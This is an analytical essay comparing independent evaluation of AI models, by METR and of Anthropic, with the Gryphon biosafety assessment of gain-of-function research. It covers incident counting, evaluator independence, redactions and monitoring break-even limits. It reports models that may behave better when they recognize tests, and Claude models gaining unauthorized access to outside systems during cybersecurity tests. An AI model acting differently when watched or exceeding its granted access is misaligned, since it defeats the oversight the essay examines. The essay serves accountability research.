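Outside evaluators can test an AI model directly, which makes them much less dependent on what insiders say. They can give a model the same task a thousand times and count the failures, whereas Gryphon never handled a virus for its assessment and could not have run a thousand accidents to see how many caused an infection. Unlike a virus, however, a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic listed as a limitation of its report that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

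Testing can also cause accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests built by an external partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. The containment failures began with an ordinary human error, as with the contaminated H5N1 sample at CDC.

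Incidents can be counted much faster when computers record the work, as Anthropic's search for these cases shows. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth among transcripts the first scan had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the company found nothing else as serious. A biosafety regulator could not search every hour of laboratory work this way.

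This also provides the denominator that Gryphon never had, but an assessor still has to choose the right one. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second figure looks far more reassuring mostly because it includes many transcripts in which the model probably had no way to reach an outside system. Neither figure gives the rate in everyday use, because the tests ran without the usual safeguards. A company that counts its own incidents, partly by having its own model read the transcripts, also has the conflict of interest that led people to distrust laboratories' reports.

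Many AI evaluators are practitioners. Gryphon's analysts had to acquire interactional expertise from virologists, but evaluators at METR design and run experiments on models. They are therefore less likely to miss something like Subbarao's point about immunity to the 1918 virus, which any influenza specialist might have noticed. But they also belong to the community they are judging. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

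Other critics think evaluators are too worried about AI rather than too friendly to the companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated advanced AI as a possible catastrophe. In the GOF dispute, too, nearly everyone who knew enough to produce an estimate had already taken a position.

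The last difference is how quickly the subject changes. Gryphon spent eight months on its draft, and the viruses it studied were still the relevant ones when it finished. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and its August report covered a more powerful one, Claude Mythos 5. An eight-month study that began with the first report would have ended after the second. Even METR's shorter reviews of the July models appeared in October and November, more than three months after the date they described. A thorough assessment of one model may therefore be of little use to people deciding about the next, unless the assessors build something they can rerun.

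### For and against contracting out

The best argument for using outsiders is that they find things insiders miss or would rather not publish. METR noticed the miscounted survey response and told the public that the monitoring was weaker than it looked. Anthropic also discovered its fourth incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so an outside review can be useful even before the outsiders read anything. Gryphon's assessment similarly exposed how little data anyone had on human error in laboratories.

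Gyges doubts that this is real oversight, because METR has a small staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. Amodei's comparison with banking leaves out the supervisor's legal power, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic answered part of this objection in October 2026, when it began giving METR access like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the six evaluators could publish their findings without a company veto. But a company can still end a voluntary arrangement, and the redactions in November show how much it can withhold without a veto.

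Those redactions also matter because an evaluator's mistakes are likely to survive when a company hides most of the important evidence from the people who could spot them. Gryphon published a thousand pages, and within a month Klotz had recalculated its results and Subbarao had found an error in its choice of comparator. Both worked outside Gryphon and needed the details in the report. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from bad ones. She also thinks companies would learn from each other's safety methods.

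Anthropic replies that publishing some of this evidence would help malicious users or competitors. NSABB faced a similar choice over the ferret papers in 2011. The danger from malicious users justifies withholding some details from everyone. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason, although a company that fears a race would say that helping competitors move faster is also a risk. A second group of evaluators with the same access could check the first group's work without publishing anything. This would catch some errors but would not give the public any more evidence.

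The other common objection is false precision. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about whether the science of evaluation is ready to be relied on as heavily as it is. A figure such as 1.97 or 1.5% can give the impression of knowledge that nobody has, as the rival pandemic estimates of 2014 and 2015 did. But because the arithmetic was explicit, Lipsitch and Inglesby could trace their disagreement with Fouchier to a few assumptions, which words such as "low" and "unacceptable" would have hidden. Numbers also make forecasts easier to prove wrong. For example, a forecast that AI will increase damage from cyberattacks tenfold is easier to test than a forecast of a "significant" increase.

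A break-even calculation like Gryphon's can set a limit on the rate of dangerous attempts without estimating the actual rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's agents carry out 100 million tasks a year, that monitoring stops 99% of dangerous actions, and that the company will tolerate one success in 100 years. Dangerous attempts can then happen no more than once a year. If monitoring stops only 90% of them, the limit falls to one attempt every ten years. Outsiders could measure the percentage stopped by planting test cases, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring would bear directly on that figure. They could then use recorded incidents to judge whether dangerous attempts are plausibly rare enough to stay within the limit.

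Someone would still have to set the tolerated level of risk. Under the EU code, the company sets it, although most of the people who would be harmed are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Charging developers for the risk they impose, as Farquhar and colleagues proposed for laboratories, would give them a reason to choose carefully, but would first require an estimate that both sides accept.
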